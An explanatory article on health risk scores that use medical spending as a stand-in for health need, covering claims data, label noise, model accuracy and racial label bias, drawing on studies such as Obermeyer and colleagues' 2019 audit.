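# Medical cost as a stand-in for health need in risk prediction: how it fails and how to audit it

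## How health risk scores are built and why they predict cost

A health risk score is a number that a model gives each patient so that an insurer or health system can rank its patients by an expected future outcome. Hileman, Mehmud and Rosenberg (2016), in *Risk Scoring in Health Insurance*, trace the idea to Florence Nightingale and the physician William Farr, who suggested that death rates at English hospitals might mislead because they ignored how patients differed. Modern American scores mostly come from claims data, the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to insurers. They usually predict what a patient's care will cost next year.

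Predicting cost is appropriate for several purposes. It is less clearly appropriate when a health system uses the score to choose patients for a care management program, which offers extra nursing, appointments and coordination to a limited number of high-risk people. The program's staff want to know who will need care. Since nobody records need, spending, which insurers do record, is used as a substitute.

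### From a bill to a decision

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman has diabetes and high blood pressure. Each time she saw a doctor, had a blood test or filled a prescription in the year that just ended, *t*−1, her insurer received a bill, called a claim. CHBRP, a program that analyses proposed health insurance laws for California's legislature, describes the contents of claims in *An Overview of Claims Data* (2021). They include procedure codes for what the clinician did, diagnosis codes for why, and drug codes for medicines.

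A claim also leaves out a lot. Morid and Sheng (2025), in *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles*, describe a hypothetical patient with six visits on three dates. Providers bundle each day's events into a bill, so an analyst cannot tell which of two same-day visits came first or whether they were related. Diagnosis codes can also be wrong. If a doctor orders a test to rule out heart disease, the claim may carry a heart disease code even though the patient does not have it. Hileman and colleagues note that some developers discard these "rule-out" codes, while others require a matching diagnosis from a second visit or a laboratory record.

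The developer computes *features*, the inputs to the model, from the year's claims. Typical features are age, sex, groups of related diagnoses and the drugs a patient takes. Some models add last year's spending. The *label* is the recorded variable that the developer trains the model to predict, here total medical spending in year *t*. Training therefore requires past data covering both years. Hileman and Steele (2016), in *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models*, compared 42 models from ten sources for the Society of Actuaries, the professional body of insurance statisticians. They tested the forward-looking models, which actuaries call prospective, by comparing their predictions from 2012 claims with actual 2013 costs. A concurrent model explains a year's costs using the same year's diagnoses, which helps in settling accounts afterwards but not in choosing which patients to contact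 at the start of the year.

Many of these models are ordinary linear regressions. The developer first divides each person's spending *z* by the average, so that a score of 1.0 means average cost:

*yᵢ* = *zᵢ* / *z̄*

The model then adds up a weight for each feature:

*ŷᵢ* = *β₀* + *β₁xᵢ₁* + *β₂xᵢ₂* + … + *βₚxᵢₚ*

Suppose the weights are 0.45 for a woman of our patient's age (including the constant *β₀*), 0.90 for diabetes and 0.25 for high blood pressure. Her score is their sum, 1.60. If average spending is $6,000, her predicted cost is $9,600.

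Her score affects her care only once someone sets a *decision threshold*, the score above which the health system enrolls or refers a patient. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a large academic hospital with two thresholds. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrollment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it alerted the primary care physician, who received background information on the patient and considered whether the program would help. If a score of 1.60 put our patient at the 85th percentile, the hospital would have alerted her doctor, who would have decided what to do next.

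The *target* is what the score should predict. Here, it is whether a patient will need the kind of care the program provides. *Need* means a burden of illness that care could relieve, whether or not the patient receives any care. Claims databases don't record need, so the developer has to train on something they do record. A label used in place of an unrecorded target is a *proxy label*.

### Which dollar figure

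"Cost" can mean at least three amounts on the same bill, and the Washington Administrative Code's *Definitions required by chapter 43.371 RCW* defines each. The billed amount is what the provider charges. The allowed amount is the maximum for the service under the contract between the insurer and provider. The paid amount is the insurer's share, after subtracting the patient's deductibles and copayments and any contributions from other payers.

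Suppose the clinic charged $300 for our patient's March visit and its contract allows $180. She has not yet met her deductible, so she owes the full $180 and the insurer pays nothing. A coworker whose plan has a $20 copayment and no deductible gets the same service there, and the insurer pays $160. A model trained on paid amounts would be given $0 for one visit and $160 for the other, although the allowed amount is $180 for both. CMS's *Reporting Financial Allowed Amounts in the T-MSIS Claims Files* (2021), a technical instruction from the federal agency that runs Medicare, recommends allowed amounts for comparing spending for this reason.

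Risk scoring usually uses allowed amounts. Hileman and Steele measured every model in their comparison against total allowed cost. The federal model that governs payments between insurers under the Affordable Care Act instead predicts the plan's liability at each level of coverage the law defines, from catastrophic to platinum, so they used the platinum version, which comes closest to allowed cost.

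### Paying plans, forecasting large bills, choosing patients

One large use of cost prediction is *risk adjustment*, which matches what a health plan receives to how sick its members are. Medicare pays private Medicare Advantage plans a fixed amount per member, set in advance from the member's expected cost. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers that attract healthier members compensate those that attract sicker ones. Hileman and colleagues point out that without risk adjustment, an insurer has a strong incentive to avoid expensive people. In both risk adjustment and premium setting, the goal is to predict spending, so the label and the target are nearly the same. *Accurate and Interpretable Machine Learning for Transparent Pricing of Health Insurance Plans* (2020) describes a model that forecasts the allowed amount per member per month for employer groups, to find groups likely to cost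 less than 95% of what the actuarial model predicts.

Insurers also want to know in advance which members will have the largest bills. In *Using massive health insurance claims data to predict very high-cost claimants*, Maisog, Li and colleagues (2019) predicted which members' allowed amounts would exceed $250,000, the point at which many reinsurance policies start to cover an insurer's losses. Such members make up 0.16% of the insured population and account for 9% of its costs. The features came from claims between April 2017 and March 2018, and the label was whether the member crossed the threshold in the following year. For budgeting, cost is not a proxy, because it is what the insurer wants to predict.

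Maisog and colleagues had more than budgeting in mind, though. They built the model to inform a care management program, and they estimated that enrolling the 500 people at highest risk would reach 199 who really were going to exceed the limit, for a net saving of $7.3 million a year. That is a projection, and it depends on the interventions working as assumed. It also shows how easily a forecast of spending becomes a way of choosing patients. (In their scheme a health professional makes the referral and weighs the score against the patient's whole clinical situation.)

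Choosing patients for a care management program is a different and harder problem. These programs are expensive and have few places, so ideally they would take the people who stand to benefit most. Finding those people would require estimating how each person would fare with the program and without it. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems avoid this by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Developers then forecast cost to find those patients. The resulting score therefore uses cost as a stand-in for need, and need as a stand-in for benefit.

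Sales material tends to treat forecasts of spending as a way to find the patients who will benefit most from care programs, and research papers can do the same. Optum's undated product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, offers to identify the individuals "who will benefit most" from population health programs, but the forecasts it describes are of expenditure and medical service needs. *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health* (2022) reports that adding social data and hospital alerts to claims makes it easier to identify members with high future spending, then recommends the approach for directing care management to the patients on whom it can have the greatest impact. These may well be the same patients, but a better forecast of spending does not show that they are.

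The uses are hard to keep apart because one product often serves all of them. Cotiviti's *DxCG Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet for a scoring system that was already on the market in 2016, lists predicting a population's future cost of care, building payment systems for providers and informing care management among the software's uses. Hileman and colleagues had cautioned in their primer that a model designed for one outcome, such as death, may not suit another, such as expenditure. A buyer who already owns a good cost model for payment still has an incentive to try it for care management.

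### The case for cost

There are good reasons to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's decision to do so "reasonable", even though they found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

The first reason for predicting cost is convenience. An insurer already holds claims for all its members in a standard format, but it usually doesn't receive laboratory results or blood pressure readings. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is available in many data sets and needs no cleaning. Some claims carry no ordinary price because the physician receives a flat fee per patient instead of a payment per service. Hileman and Steele excluded anyone with such a service, about 6% of their potential sample. Still, no measure of health covers nearly as many people as cost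 does.

Cost also provides a way to compare patients with different illnesses. Clinicians could disagree about whether a patient with failing kidneys is in greater need than one with asthma, depression and arthritis. Spending on every illness is in the same unit and can be added up, which is why Obermeyer described cost as "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone has". Using any other label requires another way to combine illnesses, and since health has many dimensions, no single way is correct.

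Sicker people need more care and, on average, receive more of it, so their medical costs tend to be higher. A list of patients ranked by expected cost will therefore have many very ill people near the top. A score that ignored expected cost would lose a good deal of information about who is ill.

Health systems run care management programs partly to reduce spending, but the patients with the highest total cost are not necessarily the ones for whom the programs save the most. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the evidence shows that these programs do not lower costs across the board. They mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on things like primary care and help at home. A program that aims to save money should therefore focus on avoidable spending, meaning the emergency visits and hospital stays that earlier care might have prevented.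 Total cost also includes much spending that the program could not have prevented.

Custom has probably mattered as much as any of these arguments. In its comparisons, the Society of Actuaries ranks products by how accurately they predict cost, so a vendor that trained its model on another label would have been at a disadvantage.

### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Two estimates of these tools' reach are easy to confuse. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), a conference abstract that preceded the full study, reports that a single algorithm affects over 70 million people. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies the product as Optum's Impact Pro. The larger figure, roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, is an industry estimate for all commercial risk-prediction tools of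 this class. Both figures date from 2019 and cover everyone the tools score, far fewer of whom get a place in a program.

Cost remains a standard label. Cotiviti's 2025 product forecasts it, and so do models in newer research. Morid and Sheng train deep neural networks on claims to predict next year's spending, with a separate channel for each type of code and each type of cost. Cost suits their purpose, which is to pay health plans correctly. Some public programs predict other outcomes. *Risk score specifications and codebook for The Hilltop Institute's Pre- Models* (Henderson, Goetschius and colleagues, 2023) documents a set of scores used in Maryland, one of which predicts an outcome based on federal quality indicators for hospital stays that good outpatient care might have prevented.

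The larger change is that some models are now trained the way language models are, on sequences of medical events. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models trained on records that Epic Systems, a maker of medical-record software, holds on 118 million patients. The label is the next event in the chart, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result, a prescription or the passage of some months. To get a forecast, the user gives the model a patient's history and has it generate many possible continuations. If 5 of 25 simulated years contain a hospital admission, the estimated risk of admission is 20%. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, November 2026) presents Epic's successor model, which has 4.3 billion parameters and can also forecast death. Researchers at health systems that contribute data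 have had access to an earlier series since February 2026. *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026) applies large pretrained models to claims from 519 hospitals, where a model of suitable size beat the usual decision-tree methods on every task.

A next-event label is not measured in dollars, but someone still has to choose which simulated events make a patient high-risk for a care management program, such as new diagnoses, deaths or visits. Waxler and colleagues show that Comet's forecasts of how many office visits, emergency visits and admissions a patient will have are well calibrated, and they describe these as forecasts of "personalized healthcare needs". But a visit is care that the patient received, so a score built on visit counts would again use a proxy label, and one fairly closely related to cost. Nagarathnam and colleagues write that further validation of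 Curiosity should assess, among other things, its performance across patient subgroups.

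## Random error in the cost label: one-off events, prices and unexplained high-cost visits

Two patients with the same illnesses, the same insurance and equally good doctors can still cost very different amounts in the same year. One of them has a fall, or happens to use an expensive hospital, or goes to a clinic that bills twice by mistake. *Label noise* is the part of the gap between spending and need that is random with respect to both need and group. In symbols, patient *i*'s spending is

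*yᵢ* = *f*(*nᵢ*) + *eᵢ*

where *f*(*nᵢ*) is the average spending of people with need *nᵢ*, and *eᵢ* is noise that averages zero at every level of need and within every group. (If one group's patients get less care for the same illness, their errors do not average zero, and the problem is label bias.)

Random error in the cost label is large because a few people account for much of the spending. In 2023, 5% of Americans accounted for nearly half of health spending, at an average of $72,918 each, according to KFF's *How Do Health Expenditures Vary Across the Population?* (2026), an analysis of a federal household survey. One long hospital stay can put an otherwise ordinary patient in that group.

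### Where the noise comes from

One-off events are the easiest source of random error to picture. The Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI) followed 5.8 million people with employer insurance from 2013 to 2017. EBRI's *Persistency in High-Cost Health Care Claims* reports that 27% of them were in the top tenth of spending in at least one year, and its *Two Percent of Population in the Top Ten Percent of Health Spending* reports that only 2% were there in all five years. These figures fall between two extremes. If the top tenth were random each year, 41% of people would be in it at least once and almost nobody would be in it all five times. If the same people always spent the most, both figures would be 10%.

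Hospital stays made up 27% of spending among people who were in the top tenth of spenders for one or two years, but only 15% among those who were there for all five years. EBRI attributes the difference to events that people recover from, such as knee and hip replacements. A hip replacement reflects a real need, but that need has often passed by the time a care management program gets a list of last year's costly patients.

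Prices add noise even when no one-off event occurs. Suppose our 58-year-old patient's clinic has negotiated a price of $180 per visit, and a clinic across town has negotiated $320 for the same service. Over ten visits, the costs of two equally sick patients, one at each clinic, would differ by $1,400. Drug prices can produce much bigger gaps. Morid and Sheng cite rheumatoid arthritis, for which the average American patient's medication in 2016 cost $717 a year on first-line treatment and $35,896 on second-line treatment. A patient who moves to second-line treatment is probably sicker than before, but not in proportion to the fiftyfold increase in cost.

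Doctors in some regions also order more tests or admit patients more readily for the same complaint. Hileman and Steele compared regions using the *predictive ratio*, a group's average predicted cost divided by its average actual cost. Forward-looking models that used only diagnoses came within 4% of actual costs in all four regions of the United States. Models that used only prescriptions predicted 90% to 92% of actual costs in the Northeast and 105% to 108% in the South. Patients taking the same drugs evidently had higher total costs in the Northeast. Hileman and Steele suggest that care patterns or overall cost levels could be responsible, but their data can't separate the two. Regional differences also count as noise only if the groups of interest are spread evenly across regions.

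Errors in the bills and in the dates they cover also affect the cost label. A clinic may send a claim twice or not at all. Some bills are still unsettled when a developer collects the data, although Maisog and colleagues computed their label after insurers had settled more than 99% of claims. Maisog and colleagues included members who had coverage for only the first month of the year being predicted. Somebody who changes insurers in February may appear to have cost very little that year.

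Missing diagnosis codes make it hard to tell whether spending was reasonable. Most pharmacy claims carry no diagnosis, according to *Attribution of Health Care Costs to Diseases*. An ACE inhibitor can treat diabetes or high blood pressure, so an analyst who has only the prescription can't tell which illness it was for. The patient's total spending is still correct, but the reason for part of it isn't recorded.

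### Finding visits that the record does not account for

An *unexplained high-cost visit* is an expensive visit that the patient's recorded illnesses and history do not account for. To find such visits, an analyst estimates what a patient with those illnesses normally costs and looks for the largest excesses. The excess is called the *residual*:

*rᵢ* = *yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*

In *Expenditure variations analysis using residuals for identifying high health care utilizers*, Yang, Delcher and colleagues (2019) studied adults in Texas Medicaid, the state's public insurance for people with low incomes. Their data covered 460,000 to 540,000 patients a year from 2011 to 2014. They grouped 21,374 diagnosis codes into 283 disease categories, then used these categories and patients' age, sex, race, disability, county and health plan to predict the logarithm of monthly spending in a regression. In 2014, the 5%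 of patients with the largest residuals cost $19,532 on average, compared with $6,588 for everyone else, but the two groups had nearly the same average score on the Charlson index, a measure of chronic disease burden (1.66 against 1.61).

Patients' ranks on these residuals had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.47 between neighboring years. Patients in the top 5% ranked, on average, between the 72nd and 78th percentiles a year later. Pure noise would not produce this correlation, so the residuals partly reflect lasting differences between patients that the model did not capture.

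Yang and colleagues could partly explain the large residuals for kidney disease. Patients with large residuals more often had end-stage disease, which the broad category had grouped with milder stages. High blood pressure was harder to explain because spending varied widely within a single code, "unspecified essential hypertension". They planned to review medical records with clinicians but had not yet done so.

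They compared their results with commercial software that flags potentially preventable readmissions. Patients with large residuals for hospital spending had several times as many of these readmissions as other patients, partly because a readmission is itself hospital spending. Spending in the following year is a fairer test, and the residual's correlation with spending on preventable readmissions that year was only about 0.10. This is weak support for treating a large residual as a sign of waste.

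A chart review traces a patient's unexpected cost to particular visits. Suppose a patient cost $32,000, while people with her diagnoses cost $10,000 on average. The reviewer sorts her claims by allowed amount and finds that $20,000 of the excess comes from one hospital stay with the diagnosis code for abdominal pain. The reviewer then reads the hospital's notes. If the hospital billed the stay twice, half of the $20,000 is an error and the label needs correcting. If she passed a kidney stone that nobody coded, the bill is right but is a poor guide to next year. If she has been losing weight and her doctors still don't know why, the bill may be the best evidence in her claims that she is seriously ill.

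(The list of unexplained visits depends on which diagnoses the analyst adjusts for. With last year's diagnoses, every new fracture is unexplained. With the same year's, as in Texas, the fracture code accounts for its own bill.)

Undiagnosed illness can be expensive. Glaubitz, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of the diagnostic odyssey of patients with suspected rare diseases*, examined German insurance claims for 1,243 patients, most of them children, whom doctors had referred to specialist centers without a clear diagnosis. Their care before the referral cost €26,999 on average, compared with €3,561 over the same period for people of the same age and sex from the same area. The patients had 50 different diagnosis codes each, compared with 26 in the comparison group. The centers diagnosed a rare disease in 25.2% of the patients and found no diagnosis for 70.9%.

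These patients were in the study because a doctor suspected something, so the results don't show how many unexplained bills in an ordinary population come from undiagnosed illness. An undiagnosed illness may also cost little, because nobody is treating it. *Investigating the impact of undiagnosed anxiety and depression*, a British study, cites an American finding that people with undiagnosed diabetes cost more than similar people without it, but less than people with a diagnosis. Still, an analyst who removes every patient with a large residual as an outlier will probably remove some of the patients a care program would most like to find.

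### What noise does to a fitted model

Linear regression usually uses *least squares*, choosing the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors, Σ(*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)². The model then estimates average spending among patients with the same features. Noise that averages zero among those patients does not change that average, so with enough data the weights are the same as they would be without the noise.

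Random error in cost makes the developer's estimates less precise. The standard error of an average over *N* patients is *σ*/√*N*, where *σ* is the spread of spending among them. If noise doubles the spread, the developer needs four times as many patients to get the same precision. An insurer with millions of members has enough patients with diabetes to do this, but it may not have enough with a rare condition. If 50 members have the condition and one of them has a $2 million bill, that bill alone adds $40,000 to the group's average.

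Squaring makes extreme cases count for even more. An error of $300,000 on one patient adds as much to the sum as errors of $3,000 on 10,000 patients. The same thing happens when analysts judge a model by *R*², the share of the variation in spending that the model accounts for:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)² / Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²

Hileman and Steele tested an experimental model that combined thousands of decision trees. Its *R*² on a million people was only 1.3%, because it predicted over $37 million for one person whose actual cost was $267,000. Without that person, *R*² was 19.7%. The extreme value here was the prediction, but an extreme bill can distort *R*² in the same way, because *R*² squares each error. On mean absolute error, which doesn't square the errors, the model did better than every commercial product in the comparison.

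Noise also limits the *R*² a model can reach. If half the variation in next year's spending is noise, even a model that measured everyone's need perfectly couldn't score above 50%. A low score can therefore come from a poor model or a noisy label.

### When the label is yes or no

Developers often turn spending into a yes/no label, such as "in the top 5% by cost". A patient with high need who had a quiet year is then simply a "no". Take an invented population of 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have high need, and a cutoff that 500 patients pass:

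| | Above the cost cutoff | Below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High need | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not high need | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Suppose a perfect detector of need flags all 1,000 high-need patients and nobody else. It would still look mediocre to an evaluator who has only the cost label. Its *precision*, the share of flagged patients who have the label, would be 300/1,000, or 30%. Its *recall*, the share of labeled patients whom it flags, would be 300/500, or 60%.

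A perfect predictor of the cost label would score 100% on both, so an evaluator comparing the two would wrongly choose it. It would flag 500 patients, 200 of whom do not have high need, and miss 700 of the 1,000 who do.

A cutoff also favors patients whose costs are volatile. Suppose one patient reliably costs $20,000 a year, and another usually costs $3,000 but has a one-in-ten chance each year of a hospital stay that brings the total to $90,000. The second patient's average is lower, at $11,700, but with a cutoff of $50,000, the first patient never gets the high-cost label and the second gets it one year in ten. A model that learns this label well will rank the second patient higher.

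### Regression to the mean

People who cost the most last year will usually cost less this year. Some of them were there because of chance, and the same bad luck rarely happens twice in a row. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. If average spending *μ* and its spread are the same in both years and the relationship is a straight line, then someone who spent *y₁* last year can expect to spend

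*μ* + *ρ*(*y₁* − *μ*)

this year, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two years. With an average of $6,000 and a correlation of 0.3, a patient who cost $106,000 can expect to cost $36,000.

Most people with very high medical costs in one period do not remain in the high-cost group in the next. *The Concentration and Persistence in the Level of Health Expenditures over Time* (Cohen, 2014) found that 19.6% of the costliest 1% of Americans in 2011 were still in the costliest 1% in 2012. Of the costliest 5% in 2002, 34% were still in that group a year later, according to *News and Numbers* from AHRQ, the federal agency that runs the survey. Maisog and colleagues found that about 37% of members whose costs had already exceeded $250,000 exceeded that amount again, compared with 0.13% of other members.

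Some of this reflects real changes in need rather than noise. Leader's Edge (2018), an insurance trade magazine, describes a study of very high-cost patients at an urban hospital system for poor and uninsured people. Fewer than half of these patients still met the study's definition of very high-cost seven months later. The costliest had terminal cancer or were receiving emergency dialysis. Some patients leave the top group because they die.

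A fitted model largely allows for regression to the mean because it gives last year's spending a weight below one. But when a program simply enrolls last year's costliest patients, their spending will fall even if the program does nothing, and a before-and-after comparison will make the drop look like savings from the program. An evaluator can avoid this error by using a comparison group of equally costly patients who were not enrolled, preferably assigned at random.

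### How accurate cost models are

The Society of Actuaries comparison is ten years old but still useful because it tested so many products on the same million people. Hileman and Steele found that the 23 forward-looking models had *R*² values between 8.6% and 24.8%. Impact Pro, the product at the center of the 2019 bias study, had values between 13.7% and 20.7%, depending on its inputs. The average absolute error was between 91% and 109% of average cost, so the prediction for one person was typically off by about as much as an average person's yearly bill.

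The same models were quite accurate for large random groups, with an average error of about 9% for groups of 1,000 people and about 3% for groups of 10,000. We would expect this drop if individual errors were independent, because the error of an average would then shrink with the square root of the group's size. This doesn't prove that the errors are harmless noise, because random groups have much the same mix of people, so an error that affects one kind of patient would not show up in this test.

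A weighted blend of several products explained 26.4% of the variation, only slightly more than the 24.8% explained by the best single model. Either the remaining variation is mostly unpredictable from claims, or all the products missed the same things.

For the most expensive 2% of people, the commercial diagnosis-only models predicted only 24% to 31% of actual spending. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable. People with the same diagnoses get the same score, but their costs vary widely, so the score will be too low for those who turn out to be the most expensive.

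Newer methods rank patients better. Langenberger, Schulte and Groene (2023), in *The application of machine learning to predict high-cost patients*, tested four methods on German claims for about 21,000 people. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-cost patient above a randomly chosen other patient. The best method, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.839 for ordinary logistic regression.

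When the outcome is rare, a model with a high AUC can still flag many people wrongly. The model that Maisog and colleagues built to predict claimants above $250,000 had an AUC of 0.912 on 9.7 million people it had not been trained on. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, it flagged 16,599 people. Of these, 4,967 exceeded $250,000, so precision was 29.9%, and recall was 33.0%. Among people who had never exceeded $250,000 before, precision was about 17%. A flagged person who cost $249,000 counts as a mistake, though, and the study doesn't report how sick the other 11,632 people were. Maisog and colleagues write that the model predicts high cost and not health needs.

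Morid and Sheng used deep learning on claims from about 111,000 Medicare patients in Utah, with one year's claims predicting the next year's cost between 2015 and 2018. They kept 20% of the patients for testing and repeated the random split twenty times. Their measure was the average percentage error:

MAPE = (100/*N*) Σ |*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*| / *yᵢ*

Their model's error was 46.8%, compared with 62.3% for the best earlier cost model and 89.3% for linear regression. The best of the networks they adapted from other medical predictions reached 59.4%. This is a substantial improvement, but the measures and patients differ from those in 2016, so it doesn't show that the error has halved since then. Everyone in the Utah data had at least two claims a year, which leaves out people who received no care. Percentage error also penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. A prediction of $5,000 for someone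 who costs $500 is off by 900%, while even a prediction of zero is off by only 100%.

The label was the amount paid, so it still reflected differences in deductibles and copayments. The model was least accurate for the patients who matter most to a care program. Its error was 28.9% for relatively healthy people and 88.7% for those who were disabled or had end-stage kidney disease.

### What each remedy discards

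The simplest remedy is to cap the label, so that any bill above, say, $250,000 counts as $250,000. Fewer than one person in a thousand reached that level in the data that Hileman and Steele used, yet the cap raised every forward-looking model's *R*² by two to seven percentage points. A cap discards the difference between a patient who costs $250,000 and one who costs $2 million. This matters little for choosing patients, since both will be near the top anyway, but it matters a great deal for paying health plans, because some conditions regularly produce bills that large.

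Taking logarithms has a broader effect. On a logarithmic scale, going from $1,000 to $10,000 counts as much as going from $10,000 to $100,000, so very large bills no longer dominate. In Yang and colleagues' Texas study, this change raised *R*² from 0.27 to 0.57, but the two figures aren't comparable because the first describes variation in dollars and the second describes variation in logarithms. Converting the mean logarithm back to dollars also understates the average cost. If two similar patients cost $1,000 and $100,000, their mean cost is $50,500, but the mean of their logarithms converts back to $10,000. Zero also has no logarithm. Yang and colleagues included only people with some spending, but a program looking for unmet need may want to find people with none.

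Standard prices address a different source of noise by replacing what each insurer agreed to pay with one fixed price per service, so that our two clinics' visits both count as, say, $200. The label then measures how much care people received rather than what the insurer will spend. It also loses any information in the price itself, for example when a hospital charges more because it takes harder cases under the same code. Standard prices don't remove the noise from accidents and regional habits. Hileman and Steele, Maisog and colleagues, and Morid and Sheng all used actual dollar amounts, so their results don't show how much standard prices would help.

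Averaging several years of spending should reduce the effect of a single bad year. A three-year average would cut the spread of the errors by 42% if they were independent from year to year, but by only 23% if errors in any two years had a correlation of 0.4, roughly what Yang and colleagues found for neighboring years. But a multi-year average is slow to reflect new illness, since two healthy years dilute the cost of a new cancer, and it excludes anyone who changes insurers or dies. Hileman and Steele lost about 39% of their potential sample by requiring just one full year of coverage.

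Finally, a developer can keep the label and change the training, for example by minimizing absolute errors instead of squared ones. The model then estimates the median patient's cost, so it will predict a low cost for a condition that is cheap for most people but very expensive for a few.

For yes/no labels, a developer can estimate how often the label is wrong and correct for it. In the invented population, 30% of high-need patients and 2.2% of the others pass the cutoff. If a model gives someone a probability *q* of passing, the probability that the person has high need is

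*p* = (*q* − 0.022) / (0.30 − 0.022)

The correction turns a 16% chance of being expensive into about a 50% chance of having high need. The developer needs a sample of reviewed charts to estimate the two error rates. The correction doesn't change the order of patients, so it won't affect who gets in if a program fills its places from the top of the list. It works only if high-need patients in every group are equally likely to pass the cutoff.

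## Systematic error: when equal need produces unequal spending

Equally ill patients in different groups often have different average costs, but corrections for noise assume their average costs are the same. Suppose a second woman has the same diabetes and high blood pressure as our 58-year-old patient. She lives two bus rides from the clinic, loses pay when she takes a morning off, and has stopped mentioning the numbness in her feet because her last doctor brushed it aside. As a result, her insurer receives fewer bills for her care than for the first woman's. If this happens more often in one group of patients than in another, the cost label understates that group's need, and a score trained on it can have *label bias*.

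More data doesn't correct this error. Suppose patients in one group cost $1,800 a year less than equally ill patients elsewhere, and individual spending has a standard deviation of $20,000. With 100 patients from the group, the standard error of their average cost is $2,000, so a developer could easily miss the gap. With a million patients, the standard error falls to $20, but the group's average cost is still $1,800 too low as a guide to need.

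Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) argue in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that when the label differs systematically from the target, extra inputs can improve a model's predictions of the label while making its predictions of the target worse. If the two differ only by independent noise, extra inputs generally improve predictions of the target.

### From feeling ill to a bill

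Before an insurer receives a bill, a patient has to notice that something is wrong, reach a clinic and convince a clinician that the problem is real. For expensive care, the patient usually also has to get a referral, accept the treatment and be able to keep it up. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

The evidence is thinnest for noticing symptoms. For *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019) ran a free clinic for Black men in Oakland, California. One man had been diagnosed with diabetes but "refused to believe it", and others thought flu shots caused sickness. These are anecdotes and don't compare groups. The paper also cites survey data in which Black men were six percentage points less likely than White men to visit a doctor, a gap that insurance and education did not fully explain.

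Reaching care depends on money and distance even for people with insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, list geography, transportation, and competing demands from jobs and child care among the barriers for poor patients. Dean, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Health Care Expenditures for Black and White US Adults*, provide some figures from a 2016 national survey of 7,062 people. They sorted neighborhoods into fifths, from those with the most low-income Black households to those with the most high-income White households. In the poorest fifth, 32% of adults reported fair or poor physical health and 12.9% had no insurance, compared with 14.5% and 4.3% in the richest fifth. Yet median spending was $881 in the poorest fifth and $1,653 in the richest. (Mean spending was much closer, at $5,123 and $5,349, because a few very large bills dominate the mean.)

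Dean and colleagues also compared Black and White adults within each fifth, adjusting for illness, income and insurance. In the three richest fifths, Black adults' odds of having any health spending were about half those of White adults. Among people in the richest fifth who had any spending, Black adults spent 30% less. In the poorest fifth, the data showed no clear racial difference in total spending. The study also adjusted for whether people had a regular source of care, which is part of access, so the comparison may understate the effect of poor access.

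Obermeyer and colleagues cite psychological research showing that physicians perceive Black patients differently, for example in their intelligence and pain tolerance, which may affect whether physicians believe them. They don't estimate how much this reduces spending.

Referral and treatment are easier to study because they generate insurance claims. Wallace, Lollo and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization*, studied 1.97 million Black and White people on Medicaid in three states, who paid little or nothing for care. Annual spending was $620 lower for Black adults than for White adults of similar age, sex and eligibility category in the same zip code. Adjusting for 141 categories of recorded illness reduced the gap to $413, and comparing patients who also had the same usual clinician or institution reduced it to $317. Distance and ability to pay therefore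 can't explain most of this gap, and neither can differences in where people go for care.

With the same adjustment for illness, Black adults were slightly more likely than White adults to have any primary care during the year, but they had 17 fewer primary care visits and 16 fewer visits to office-based specialists per 100 people. Much of the difference seems to arise after a patient first reaches a clinic. Fewer specialist visits could mean fewer referrals or fewer kept appointments, and claims data can't distinguish the two.

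Black adults with opioid use disorder were 13.9 percentage points less likely to receive medication for it, and those with diabetes filled fewer prescriptions for diabetes drugs. But Black adults filled more prescriptions for blood pressure drugs, had higher rates of breast and cervical cancer screening, and made 16 more emergency visits per 100 people.

Wallace and colleagues think Black patients' lower spending more likely reflects underuse of care than unnecessary care for White patients, partly because Black patients made more emergency visits of a kind that primary care might have prevented. Under either explanation, equally ill patients have different costs, so the distinction hardly matters for a score that ranks patients by cost. Costs would also differ if both groups received the same care but one mostly used clinics with lower negotiated prices.

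### The Oakland trial

Studies of insurance claims can't easily show whether the way a doctor and patient interact affects how much care the patient receives, because patients aren't matched with doctors at random. Alsan and colleagues randomly assigned patients to doctors in the fall and winter of 2017–2018. They recruited 1,374 men, mostly in Black barbershops, and offered them free health screening, $50 for attending, and a free ride if they had no transport. About half came, and 637 completed the study.

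At the clinic, a tablet showed each man a photograph of his assigned doctor. Six of the fourteen doctors were Black, and the others were White or Asian American. Each man then chose privately from four screenings (body mass index, blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol) and a flu shot, and he could change his choices after meeting the doctor.

Before meeting their doctor, men in the two groups chose about the same number of services. Afterward, those with a Black doctor were 18 percentage points more likely to take up preventive services. The difference was 20 points for the diabetes test and 26 points for the cholesterol test, both of which required a blood sample.

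The photograph alone didn't affect the men's choices, which suggests that the result wasn't simply due to aversion to doctors of another race. Alsan and colleagues favor better communication as the explanation, and men talked more about their health problems with Black doctors. An earlier version of the paper (Alsan, Garrick and Graziani, 2018) reported that the effects were strongest among men who mistrusted the medical system or had little experience of routine care.

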